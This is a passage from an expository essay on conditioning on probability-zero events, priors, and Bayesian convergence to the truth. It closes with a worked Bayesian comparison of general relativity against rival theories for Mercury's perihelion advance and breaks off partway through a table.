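$$P(\text{within } 30^\circ \text{ of the equator}) = \frac{2(\pi/3)\sin\varepsilon}{2\pi\sin\varepsilon} = \frac13$$

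The other shape is a wedge between two nearby meridians, like a slice of an orange. At latitude φ its width is proportional to cos φ, so it is widest at the equator and comes to a point at each pole. If the meridians are δ radians apart, the area of the wedge between latitudes a and b is δ(sin b − sin a). This gives

$$P(\text{within } 30^\circ \text{ of the equator}) = \frac{\delta\,(\sin 30^\circ - \sin(-30^\circ))}{\delta\,(\sin 90^\circ - \sin(-90^\circ))} = \frac12$$

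Both ratios are exact for every width, so making the shapes thinner never makes the answers agree. Moving the tips of the wedges changes the answer again. The table gives the results for the whole great circle through the poles.

| Shape that shrinks to the circle | Within 30° of the equator | Within 30° of a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Band of constant width | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wedges that meet at the poles | 0.50 | 0.13 |
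| Wedges that meet on the equator | 0.13 | 0.50 |

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *The Origins and Legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes how Joseph Bertrand calculated the chance that two random points on a sphere are close together. For a distance of 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree), comparing areas gives about 1 in 473,000. Bertrand then supposed that we know the great circle through both points and treated equal arcs as equally probable. That gives 2 in 2,160, which is hundreds of times larger. Émile Borel explained the mistake in 1909. A circle without width has probability zero, so we have to consider a thin bundle of great circles through the first point. The bundle is widest 90° away from that point and narrows to nothing at the point itself. Allowing for this narrowing brings the second answer down to the first.

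The problem also arises without spheres. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) discusses two independent quantities, X and Y, that both follow the standard bell curve. If we learn that they are equal, we can express this as X − Y = 0 or as X/Y = 1. Conditioning on the first equation makes the density of X proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at zero. Conditioning on the second makes it proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which is zero there. The probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.52 with the first equation and 0.22 with the second.

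### Kolmogorov: a whole family of circles

Andrey Kolmogorov's solution was to stop conditioning on a single circle. The observer first specifies a family of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and then finds conditional probabilities for the whole family at once. If the family consists of the meridians, labelled by their longitude λ, the probabilities have to satisfy

$$P(A \text{ and } \lambda \in S) = \int_S P(A \mid \lambda)\,dP(\lambda)$$

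for every range S of longitudes. Let A be "the point is within 30° of the equator". This region covers half of the sphere, and half of every wedge, so the left side is always half the probability of S. Setting P(A | λ) to 1/2 satisfies the equation, and setting it to 1/3 does not. If the family instead consists of the parallels of latitude, the same method gives a uniform distribution along each of them, including the equator.

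The cosine answer is consistent with the symmetry of the sphere, although it may seem to break it. Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that the family of meridians is less symmetrical than the sphere, because only rotations about the poles turn meridians into other meridians. A uniform distribution on every meridian would violate conglomerability, because the observer would give A a probability of 1/2 before learning the longitude and 1/3 afterwards, whatever the longitude was.

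Kolmogorov's method gives up the idea that A and B alone determine the probability of A given B. Probabilities conditional on the same circle can differ depending on which family of circles it is treated as part of. Easwaran quotes statisticians who find this unacceptable, because someone who learns only that two quantities are equal still needs one answer. He replies with a puzzle in which two of three prisoners will die, and prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will. The guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 reasons that either he or prisoner 2 will survive, so his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. It is still 1/3 if the guard was equally likely to name either of the others when both were going to die. Prisoner 3 has to consider what else the guard could have said, as well as the fact that prisoner 1 will die. The reply is good because the puzzle involves nothing infinite.

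Kolmogorov's approach gives answers that are unique only up to a set of probability zero, which also leaves a technical gap. We could assign any distribution to one chosen meridian and the equation above would still hold, because a single meridian contributes nothing to the integral. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), who defend the approach in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, acknowledge this gap but consider it harmless in practice, since the chance of observing the altered case is zero. When a continuous density generates the probabilities, as it does here, we can also require the answer that density gives. Easwaran knows of no similar rule that covers every case.

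### Jaynes: specify the limit

Jaynes applied the finite-sets policy to geometry. He thought the words "great circle" were ambiguous until someone said which limit produces the circle, and that without a limiting process it makes no sense to speak of a conditional distribution. *Uniform Distributions on p-Balls and the Singular Role of $p=1,2,\infty$* (2024) quotes his remark that people who expect a uniform distribution have a band in mind, "yet one eating slices of an orange might presuppose the other".

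Jaynes and Kolmogorov agree about the band and the wedge. Jaynes's rule also covers shapes that don't come from an obvious family, such as Hájek's lopsided strips. But it gives no answer to someone who knows only that the point is on the equator, not even a probability of 1/2 for the western hemisphere.

We could fill this gap with a default limit. Trésor and Lukashchuk ask the modeller to choose a measure of distance along with the prior, then let the point's distance from the circle shrink to zero. Ordinary distance along the surface gives a uniform distribution on every great circle, while distance on a flat map whose axes are latitude and longitude gives the cosine distribution on a meridian. The modeller still has to choose between such measures, and surface distance cannot be right for every kind of evidence. If someone reads off the point's longitude, using surface distance would change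 the observer's probability from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever the reading was.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek argues that we should treat conditional probability as basic and define the probability of A as its probability given something certain, rather than define conditional probability from unconditional probability. He supports this with cases that involve no infinity. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even for someone who has no credence at all about whether Joe will toss it.

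Popper had already developed a system of this kind. Its central axiom is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid B \text{ and } C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

If C is certain and B has probability zero, this becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true whatever P(A | B) is. The system therefore allows a probability given the half-circle, but 1/3 and 1/2 are equally acceptable, so someone has to supply the number. Kemeny showed that, for a language with finitely many basic sentences, such assignments amount to a ranked list of ordinary probability functions. To condition on B, we go down the list to the first function that gives B a positive probability and apply the ratio formula to it.

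This approach gives each circle a single conditional distribution, but it must violate conglomerability in some cases. If symmetry makes every distribution uniform, the observer's credence in A again falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whichever longitude they learn. Easwaran describes a way to avoid this for every choice of poles at once, but it requires strong assumptions about infinite sets, treats different points of the sphere very unequally, and doesn't work for parallels of latitude.

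Propositions with probability zero also complicate independence. In ordinary probability theory, two definitions of "A is independent of B", P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) and P(A | B) = P(A), are equivalent whenever B has positive probability. But if A and B are both "the point is on the equator", which has probability 0, they give different results. The proposition is independent of itself under the first definition, because 0 = 0 × 0, but not under the second, because its probability given itself is 1. Fitelson and Hájek (2017), in *Declarations of independence*, accept that such definitions are not equivalent and conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about independence needs rethinking.

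Alfréd Rényi also treated conditional probability as basic, but he allowed conditioning only on selected events. He mainly wanted to make sense of improper priors. For example, he could give equal probabilities to the members of any finite set of whole numbers without assigning a probability to the set of all whole numbers. His early theory includes Kolmogorov's method as a special case. His later theory adds an axiom that, as Easwaran explains, rules out conditioning on events of probability zero, so it doesn't help with the great circle.

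Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of conditioning on events of probability zero and concludes that it is mostly more trouble than it is worth. That seems right for measurements, because no real instrument produces evidence of probability zero.

### What instruments report

If a device that gives longitude to the nearest degree reads 20°, the point is between 19.5° and 20.5°, which had a probability of 1/360. The ratio formula therefore applies, and it gives a probability of 1/2 that the point is within 30° of the equator. Another device might beep whenever the point is within 1° of a chosen great circle through the poles. The beep has a probability of about 0.017, and after hearing it, the observer's probability for the same region should be almost exactly 1/3. The answers differ because the devices provide different evidence, so there is no paradox.

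Trésor and Lukashchuk used a simulation to test how much such details matter. They generated random orientations of an object and kept only those whose horizontal direction was close to a set value. "Close" meant a small angle in space in one version and a small difference between dial readings in the other. Two analysts, each assuming one of these meanings, then inferred the object's upward tilt from a noisy sensor. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the analyst who assumed the correct meaning produced 90 per cent intervals that contained the true tilt about 90 per cent of the time. The other analyst's intervals were unreliable when the sensor was noisy, but the two analysts agreed when the noise was small.

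Exact values are still convenient for calculation. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the unknown is the rate θ of a random process such as radioactive decay. The prior density is 4θ exp(−2θ), and the evidence is a waiting time y. Treating y as exact gives a posterior mean of 3/(2 + y), which is 1 for a wait of 1 minute. But a clock that reads to the nearest tenth of a minute shows only that the wait was between 0.95 and 1.05 minutes. That interval has a prior probability of about 0.03, and conditioning on it gives a posterior mean of 1.0004. The exact formula is a good approximation here because the densities are continuous and the interval is narrow.

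### Why rounding does not help hypotheses

A prior can give every possible reading a positive probability and still give zero to every exact hypothesis. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) models a world as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and evidence as a finite stretch from its beginning. He requires a prior to give every such stretch a positive probability. The prior for a fair coin meets this requirement but gives every complete sequence probability zero, as we saw with the endless run of heads.

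An observer can safely calculate what a hypothesis predicts even if she gives it probability zero. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.5 gives ten heads in a row with probability 1/1,024, even if her density assigns that bias probability zero. She doesn't need the ratio formula for this, because her statistical model specifies a likelihood for every bias it includes. But these likelihoods don't give the hypothesis a positive posterior.

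Suppose an observer spreads her credence evenly over laws of gravity in which the force falls off with some power of distance between 1 and 3. No matter how precisely a rounded measurement narrows the power to a range around 2, her credence that it is exactly 2 stays at zero, as it did for the exactly fair coin. Rounding the hypothesis too would only replace the exact law with an approximate one.

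Treating conditional probability as primitive doesn't change this, because Popper's axiom reduces to the usual ratio whenever the evidence has positive probability. His system can assign probabilities to predictions conditional on a law of probability zero, but evidence with positive probability cannot raise the law's own probability above zero. This suited Popper, who held that universal laws have probability zero.

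Evidence can raise a zero prior only if the evidence had probability zero. Measuring the power to infinitely many decimal places would provide such evidence, and so would learning the exact long-run frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses. Because an observer's precision is finite, she will never have such evidence or need to interpret it.

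## An endless stream of digits: when a positive prior leads to the truth and when it does not

An observer watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s, and before each digit appears she gives a probability that it will be a 1. The stream might record coin tosses or the successive binary digits of a constant of nature. If she gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no finite stretch of digits can raise it. If she gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, a theorem limits how badly she can predict over the whole stream. If her prior is positive only near the truth, the guarantee is weaker, and she sometimes reaches a false conclusion.

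### What a small prior costs

Suppose that the observer has a numbered list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every finite string of digits. Her own probability for a string x, written ξ(x), is the average of these, weighted by her priors. Let H be the true hypothesis and w its prior. No term in the average is negative, so the average is at least as large as the term that H contributes:

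$$\xi(x) \ge w\,P(x\mid H) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{P(x\mid H)}{\xi(x)} \le \ln\frac1w$$

Hutter calls the first inequality dominance. The logarithm in the second compares the observer with someone who knew H from the start. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so the logarithm is a sum of her losses on each digit. Her loss on a particular digit may be negative by luck, but if H is true her expected loss never is, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. Her expected losses therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), even over infinitely many digits.

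Take a prior of 2^−1000, or about one in 10³⁰¹. The limit is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats (units of natural logarithm). If H fixes every digit in advance, she can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, and a probability of 0.99 or less at most about 69,000 times. If H describes a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, each forecast of 0.5 adds 0.082 nats on average toward that limit, so the expected number of forecasts at or below 0.5 is at most about 8,400. These bounds hold even if the digits aren't independent, and however many rival hypotheses there are.

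For a continuum of hypotheses there is no single w to put into the formula. Hutter gives the corresponding result for smooth families with d adjustable parameters, where the total loss after n digits grows without limit but very slowly, like (d/2) ln n. An observer who spreads her credence evenly over the biases of a coin that is in fact fair loses about 6 nats in a million tosses, and she would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ tosses to lose 693. So a zero prior inside a smooth family can lead to a smaller prediction loss than a tiny positive prior, although the observer never comes to believe that the coin is exactly fair.

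A positive prior can also lead her to the true hypothesis itself. *Mechanical Turkeys*, by Belot, considers an observer who knows that the stream is one of a countable list of sequences and gives each a positive prior. Some finite set of the false sequences holds so much of the credence that all the other false ones together have less than a hundredth of the true sequence's prior. Each sequence in that set eventually gets a digit wrong, and once they all have, the true sequence's probability is above 0.99. The same argument works with a millionth in place of a hundredth. Belot adds that this is harder for observers who must compute their forecasts. Those who can learn a wide range of patterns cannot, in general, become highly confident in their predictions or use a prior that reflects all their background knowledge.

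### Why the observer expects to succeed

Two older theorems apply to every kind of prior. Paul Lévy's 1937 theorem concerns any yes-or-no question about the whole stream, such as whether it contains infinitely many 1s. With probability 1, the observer's credence in the correct answer tends to 1.

A betting argument shows why her credence should settle down at all. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the answer is yes and always sells at her current credence. Her credence now is the average of the credences she might have after the next digit, so she always considers the ticket a fair gamble. If she plans to buy it whenever the price is 1/3 or less and sell when the price reaches 2/3, each completed round earns at least a third of a dollar, and an unfinished round can lose at most a third. Fair gambles have an expected gain of zero, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most one.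 The same reasoning works for any other pair of prices, so the probability that her credence keeps swinging up and down without settling is zero.

Joseph Doob's theorem of 1948 concerns hypotheses about chances, such as the bias of a coin. It implies that the posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis as data accumulate, except when the true hypothesis belongs to some set that the prior gives probability zero. This requires that different hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data. Tosses can't show, for example, whether a biased coin is a nickel or a dime.

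In both theorems "with probability 1" means probability according to the observer's own prior. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, stresses that the theorems therefore give no outside guarantee that the observer will learn the answer. They imply that an observer with coherent credences cannot doubt that she will learn it. This can be very weak reassurance. An observer who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three will stay wrong for ever if the coin has any other bias. Doob's theorem still applies to her, because her prior gives all other biases probability zero.

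Doob's exceptions form a set of prior probability zero, so a hypothesis with a positive prior cannot be one of them, and the guarantee holds if that hypothesis is true. A hypothesis whose own prior is zero might be an exception, even if every neighborhood of it has positive prior probability.

### Positive everywhere, and still wrong

A prior has full support if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood, however small, of every hypothesis. The uniform prior over a coin's bias has full support, although it gives each exact bias probability zero. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, full support is enough for the posterior to converge to the true chances, whatever they are.

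Freedman also proved that a positive prior is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose that a machine prints whole numbers at random, and that an observer wants to learn the probability of each number. Freedman constructed a prior that is positive in every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet leads the observer to certainty about a different one. Here two distributions are neighbours if they nearly agree about some finite set of numbers. They can still disagree greatly about the rest, so a hypothesis that is near the truth in this sense may predict the rare large numbers badly.

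Many Bayesians answered that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, therefore looked at priors that practising statisticians had recommended. In one everyday example, an observer takes many readings of a fixed quantity, each equal to the true value plus an error. She doesn't know how the errors are distributed, except that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. Her prior for the quantity is a bell curve. For the errors she uses a symmetrical version of the Dirichlet prior, a standard way of choosing a probability distribution at random. She centres it on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

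If no two readings are exactly equal, her estimate is essentially the one she would get by assuming that the errors follow the Cauchy curve itself. That assumption is harmless for many error distributions. Diaconis and Freedman chose a distribution with three humps, the tallest at zero.

Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the true value is 0, that 20 per cent of the errors are very close to 0, and that 40 per cent are near 10 and 40 per cent near −10. The central hump can still be the tallest if it is narrow enough. A Cauchy curve centred on θ gives a reading x a density proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), so the best candidate for θ is the one with the smallest average of ln(1 + (x − θ)²). For the true value and for a rival at 10, the averages are

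$$\theta = 0:\quad 0.8\ln 101 \approx 3.69 \qquad\qquad \theta = 10:\quad 0.2\ln 101 + 0.4\ln 401 \approx 3.32$$

The difference is 0.37, so a typical reading favours 10 over 0 by a factor of about 1.45, and enough readings will outweigh any prior preference for 0. By symmetry, the same is true of −10. With a large sample, the estimate is therefore near 10 about half the time and near −10 the other half. Both the mean and the median of the readings would have converged to 0.

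Giving a hypothesis a point mass, as Haldane and Jeffreys proposed for universal laws, protects that hypothesis but may do so at the expense of others. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, start with a prior over distributions on the whole numbers that always leads to the truth, and mix it with a point mass on a single distribution. If the true distribution produces large numbers fairly often, and the original prior gives them far too little probability, the posterior can concentrate on that single distribution even though it is false.

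The observer can avoid these failures by choosing the prior carefully. One reliable method works like breaking a stick of length 1. She breaks off a random fraction as the probability of the number 1, then a random fraction of what remains as the probability of 2, and so on. Freedman showed that she can first express almost any opinion about, say, the first thousand numbers and leave only the rest to the stick. Every prior on this problem therefore has close neighbours that lead to the truth, whatever the truth is. However, full support alone does not distinguish these priors from the ones that fail.

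### Will the digits ever repeat?

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether the stream eventually repeats one block of digits forever, as the binary expansion of a fraction does. Every finite string can continue either way. An observer can give every repeating sequence a positive prior, because there are only countably many, but she doesn't have to. Even a prior with full support can fix her answer in advance. The prior for a fair coin gives the repeating sequences a total probability of zero, so an observer who uses it will answer "no" whatever she sees. An observer who divides all her credence among the repeating sequences will always answer "yes".

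Belot calls a prior open-minded about the question if, after any finite string, some further digits would raise the credence in "yes" to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. One of Belot's examples shows why someone might want such a prior. A stream records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. The moon's motion may well be chaotic, but it might be periodic with a very complicated pattern. It would be odd to decide in advance that some finite record must settle the matter for good.

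An observer can form a simple open-minded prior by putting half her credence on a fair coin and half on a list of the repeating sequences. The first sequence gets nine tenths of that second half, the next nine hundredths, and so on. Suppose the first sequence is 000… and the stream begins with ten 0s. The weight of the fair coin has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, while the first sequence has kept all of its weight, so her credence that the digits repeat is now above 0.998. Next come five digits, each chosen to contradict whichever repeating sequence has the most weight left. Each reduces the weight of the repeating sequences at least ninefold and the weight of the fair coin only twofold, and after all five her credence is below 1/2. Then the stream follows one of the repeating sequences that are still possible, and her credence rises again. A stream can repeat this pattern forever, in which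 case she never settles on whether the digits repeat.

By the betting argument above, she gives such streams probability zero. Belot shows that in another sense they are typical. Suppose two players build an endless stream by taking turns, each adding any finite number of digits. A set of streams is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the result out of the set. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible, and call a property typical if only a meagre set of streams lacks it. On every turn, the second player can add digits that push the observer's credence above 1/2 and then digits that pull it below. The first player can't prevent this, because under an open-minded prior both moves are possible after any string. The streams on which she reaches a stable answer therefore form a meagre set, so she fails on typical streams even though she is certain that she will succeed.

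Belot grants that failure alone is not a fault, because every method that remains open-minded in this way fails on typical streams. He objects to the observer's certainty that she will succeed. It seems sensible for an observer facing a hard problem to choose the best prior she can find and still think that she may fail, but the probability axioms forbid this. Banning open-minded priors would not help much either. If the stream records whether it snows each day, every Bayesian forecaster is certain that her forecasts will match the long-run frequencies, yet for each forecaster the set of streams on which they do match is meagre.

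### Small in which sense?

The probability of a set of streams depends on the observer's prior, but whether the set is meagre depends only on which streams share long beginnings, so it is the same for everyone. Belot's result therefore looks like an independent check on the observer's confidence. Huttegger objects in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, and that no one has to give a set positive probability just because it is topologically large.

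Cisewski and colleagues go further in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), arguing that the topological standard of modesty defeats itself because it requires extreme prior credences of its own. In the game, the second player can alternate between adding 1s until they make up 99 per cent of the digits and adding 0s until the 1s make up less than 1 per cent. The share of 1s then swings back and forth for ever, so on a typical stream, in the topological sense, it never approaches a limit. An observer who let this guide her credences would have to be sure that a coin's long-run frequency will never settle, which is itself an extreme credence. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty instead by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes.

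This seems to answer the suggestion that a rational observer should give some probability to every topologically large set of failures. It does not address Belot's other point, that the observer's certainty of success comes from her own prior and gives nobody else information about how she will do.

Huttegger also questions how much open-mindedness is desirable. No prior can be open-minded about every set of streams, because some sets must have probability zero from the start. Closing one's mind can also be reasonable. For example, someone who thinks the stream comes from a coin with some fixed rational bias may at first allow for a two-headed or two-tailed coin. After seeing one 0 and one 1, she will be certain that the digits never become constant.

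Huttegger's main reply concerns finite observers. If every finite string has positive probability, then any string can continue into streams on which the observer succeeds and streams on which she fails, and no observation could ever show which kind she is watching. He therefore borrows a construction of Kolmogorov's that treats two propositions as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. The set of failures is then the same as the impossible proposition, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions.

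The construction suits an observer who cares only about what finite data can reveal, but it is a problem for anyone interested in exact hypotheses. If the prior is spread evenly over the coin's possible biases, "the coin is exactly fair" also has probability zero, so it too merges with a contradiction. Huttegger notes that the prior determines which hypotheses are lost this way, and that an observer can keep particular sequences by giving them positive probability. The construction therefore leaves open which prior to choose.

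Others, including Adam Elga (2016) and Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2019), have tried to allow for modesty by giving up countable additivity. In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues found that the credences these proposals recommend can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which is worse than wavering.

Success also depends on the question the observer asks. Zaffora Blando sorts questions by their complexity and finds that for many of them success is typical in both senses. The easiest are those whose answer changes only slightly when distant digits change. If the stream is the binary expansion of a temperature, the first 20 digits fix the temperature to within about a millionth of the scale. An observer whose prior has full support will converge to the right value for every stream. But above a certain level of complexity, every class contains questions like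 Belot's.

A hypothesis that specifies one exact sequence causes no such trouble. Suppose the observer gives a positive prior to the stream being exactly 1000…, and to every finite string. If the stream is different, a wrong digit will eventually rule the hypothesis out. If the stream is 1000…, the total probability of the other sequences that still fit the data shrinks towards zero, so her credence tends to 1. Belot's difficulty arises for a whole class of sequences scattered so densely that every finite string is the start of some of them.

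### Choosing a prior by listing surprises

Nobody has opinions detailed enough to translate directly into a prior on a space this large. Statisticians usually pick a prior that makes the calculations manageable and behaves well in the long run. In *Testing for Priors* (2026), Lopez-Wild proposed a method that starts from the data an observer would find surprising. His example is a student who tests irregular coins made of an unfamiliar material. She can't say how probable each sequence of tosses is, but she would be surprised to see 101010101010 or 11111111.

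In this method, the student first writes a program that lists longer and longer surprising strings in stages, with each stage covering only streams that the previous one covered. Then she keeps only the priors that give the streams in stage n a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. Lopez-Wild calls these priors compatible with the student's test. Finally, the student chooses among them.

Suppose that stage n covers the streams that begin with n repetitions of "10". The prior for a fair coin passes, since it gives them a probability of 1/4ⁿ. A prior that puts 1 per cent on the endless alternation 101010… fails at stage 7, where the limit is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. Every compatible prior must give the endless alternation probability zero, because it belongs to every stage and the limits shrink towards zero. The student only meant that endless alternation would be odd, but if some mechanism inside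 the coin did make it alternate for ever, she could never come to believe it. Her list of surprises creates the kind of zeros that Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent, so she would have to leave off any pattern she wants to be able to learn.

Every test has at least one compatible prior, since someone could put all her credence on one stream that the first stage leaves out. That prior would be absurd, which shows how little compatibility requires. Lopez-Wild also states that a computer can always calculate some compatible prior, but this theorem needs an extra condition on the test. His construction follows the unlisted strings and divides the probability equally wherever they branch, which works if a computer can tell which branches remain open. But the test's program may list every continuation of a branch after the branch has received its share. Some tests leave only streams that no computer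 can generate. No computable prior can be confined to those streams, because a computer could then generate one of them by always following a branch with positive probability.

For the third step, Lopez-Wild suggests mixing compatible priors when several seem equally good. Dominance applies here too. If a prior has weight π in the mixture, someone who holds that prior expects to lose at most ln(1/π) nats by predicting with the mixture instead, and is certain that the mixture's probabilities will eventually agree with hers. The student still has to choose the weights, and Lopez-Wild acknowledges that subjective and objective Bayesians will disagree about them, as they always have.

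## Mercury's orbit: general relativity on a short list of theories

Astronomers in the 1920s assessed Einstein's theory by comparing it with a few named rivals, not by starting from a prior over endless streams of data. Mercury's orbit was one of the tests. The measurements survive, so we can follow the calculation from prior to posterior. General relativity has a positive prior in this calculation because the person doing it puts the theory on the list and assigns it a positive probability.

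### An unexplained 43 arcseconds

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives the observed advance as 5,599.7 arcseconds per century, about a degree and a half (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Most of this, 5,025.6 arcseconds, is only apparent and comes from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. The pull of the other planets adds about 531.5, more than half of it from Venus. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 42.6, give or take 0.9.

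The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier published the discrepancy in 1859, using 397 Paris observations of Mercury and 14 of its passages across the Sun. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Simon Newcomb recalculated it as 42.95 arcseconds in 1882, and that to explain it, some astronomers looked for unseen matter near the Sun and others changed the law of gravitation.

Le Verrier had good reason to try unseen matter first. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and he had worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle then found Neptune within one degree of that position. But astronomers never found Vulcan, the planet that was supposed to disturb Mercury, despite several reported sightings. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times the mass of Mercury,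 enough for people to have noticed it since antiquity. Other proposed causes were rings of fine matter around the Sun and a slight flattening of the Sun.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall reviewed these explanations in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* and concluded that none worked. He suggested that gravity might not weaken exactly with the square of distance. If the force is proportional to 1/r^(2+δ), the perihelion advances by about πδ radians on each orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, and Hall found that an exponent of 2.00000016 would give the observed advance of 43 arcseconds per century.

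Einstein's theory of 1915 gives an advance on each orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and eccentricity of the orbit. Astronomers already had values for all of these. Putting them in gives 42.98 arcseconds per century, with no constant left to adjust.

### Exactly 2, or 2.00000016

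As we saw earlier, an astronomer who spreads her credence evenly over all exponents from 1 to 3 can never come to believe that the exponent is exactly 2, or exactly 2.00000016. Discover's *The Inverse-What Law?* describes an analysis that treated the exponent as continuous in this way. The positions and velocities of the eight planets on a single day in April 2009 gave a 95 per cent probability that the exponent lies between 1.989 and 2.052, which is compatible with Newton's law.

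A second astronomer puts half her credence on exactly 2, as Haldane did with "all black", and spreads the rest evenly from 1 to 3. If we treat the 2009 result as a bell curve, its height at 2 is about 11, while the even density has a height of 0.5. Their ratio, 22, is the Bayes factor in favour of exactly 2, and it raises her credence in the exact law from 0.5 to 0.96.

Mercury's perihelion is a far more sensitive test. If the exponent were exactly 2 and there were no unseen matter, the unexplained advance should be zero. The measured value is 42.6 arcseconds per century, more than forty times its uncertainty. The second astronomer's credence in exactly 2 falls almost to zero, and she moves to exponents very close to Hall's. But under Hall's law the extra advance per orbit is the same for every planet, so Venus should gain about 17 arcseconds per century and the Earth about 10. General relativity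 gives 8.6 and 3.8. Berche and Medina note that Hall's exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. Neither astronomer could have found the right answer, because their priors covered only power laws and general relativity is not one.

Popper concluded that simple, precise theories must be less probable than vague ones, because a special case can never be more probable than the family that contains it. For example, "the exponent is exactly 2" is a special case of "the exponent is between 1 and 3". Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, replies that we should compare the special case with the rest of the family. Removing one value from a continuum does not affect an average over it, so the rest of the family predicts the data just as the whole family did. "Exactly 2" can easily be more probable than "some other power".

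Rosenkrantz's example is Venus. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the centre of Venus's small circle can lie anywhere on the line from the Earth to the Sun, and Copernicus's theory in effect places it at the Sun. Rosenkrantz divides the possible arrangements into three kinds, only one of which fits the phases of Venus seen through the telescope. Copernicus's theory requires that kind, while Ptolemy's spreads its probability over all three, so the phases favour Copernicus by a factor of 3. If observations could have placed the centre at the Sun to within a tiny error, the factor would have been enormous. But the reply works only if the special case has a prior point mass.

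### Jefferys and Berger's comparison

In 1921 Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who still believed in rings of matter near the Sun, used Mercury to argue against general relativity. Harold Jeffreys answered that there was not enough matter there to account for Mercury's motion. Jeffreys had not yet developed his Bayesian tests, but *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) uses Poor's figures to give the Bayesian argument that Jeffreys might have made later.

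Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger take the 1.4 to be a "probable error", meaning that half of all measurements should fall within 1.4 of the true value. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0. If general relativity is true, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with that standard deviation. The height of this curve is 0.16 at 41.6, compared with 0.20 at its peak.

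The rival is what Jefferys and Berger call a "fudged Newtonian" theory, meaning any account with an adjustable quantity that could be fitted to Mercury, such as the mass of a ring, the flattening of the Sun or the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. To calculate its likelihood, they need a prior for α, the advance in Mercury's perihelion that it would produce. They use a bell curve centred on zero because Newton's theory had worked well, which made small departures more believable than large ones, and because α could have been positive or negative. They choose a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds because a gravitational effect that moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 arcseconds would also have detectably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars.

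Adding the measurement error widens this curve slightly, to √(50² + 2²) = 50.04. Its height at 41.6 is 0.0056, and the Bayes factor, calculated from unrounded heights, is

$$B = \frac{P(41.6 \mid \text{general relativity})}{P(41.6 \mid \text{fudged Newtonian theory})} \approx 28.6$$

Both theories are compatible with the measurement. A version of the rival with α fixed at 41.6 would fit better than general relativity, by a factor of 1.24. But nobody had a reason to pick that version before the measurement, and most of the rival's probability was spread over advances that astronomers did not observe.

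The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, as Jefferys and Berger admit, so they let the width vary. A narrow prior gives 41.6 very little probability, and a wide one spreads its probability thinly, so the rival does best with a standard deviation just under 42, where the factor is still 27.76. They also show that the factor is at least 15 for any prior, bell curve or not, that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides. This bound doesn't cover a prior that peaks near 41.6, but such a prior would be hard to defend without looking at the data first.

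A better measurement strengthens the case. Berche and Medina's figures give a factor of about 69 if we treat their uncertainty, 0.94 before rounding, as a standard deviation and keep the rival's prior at 50.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

Once the rival's prior is wide, widening it further increases the Bayes factor for general relativity almost in proportion. The middle column of the table shows this for Poor's measurement. The last column uses a hypothetical measurement of 48.9, three standard deviations above Einstein's prediction.

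| Standard deviation of the rival's prior (arcseconds) | Factor for general relativity if the advance is 41.6 | Factor if it is 48.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 | 5,600 |
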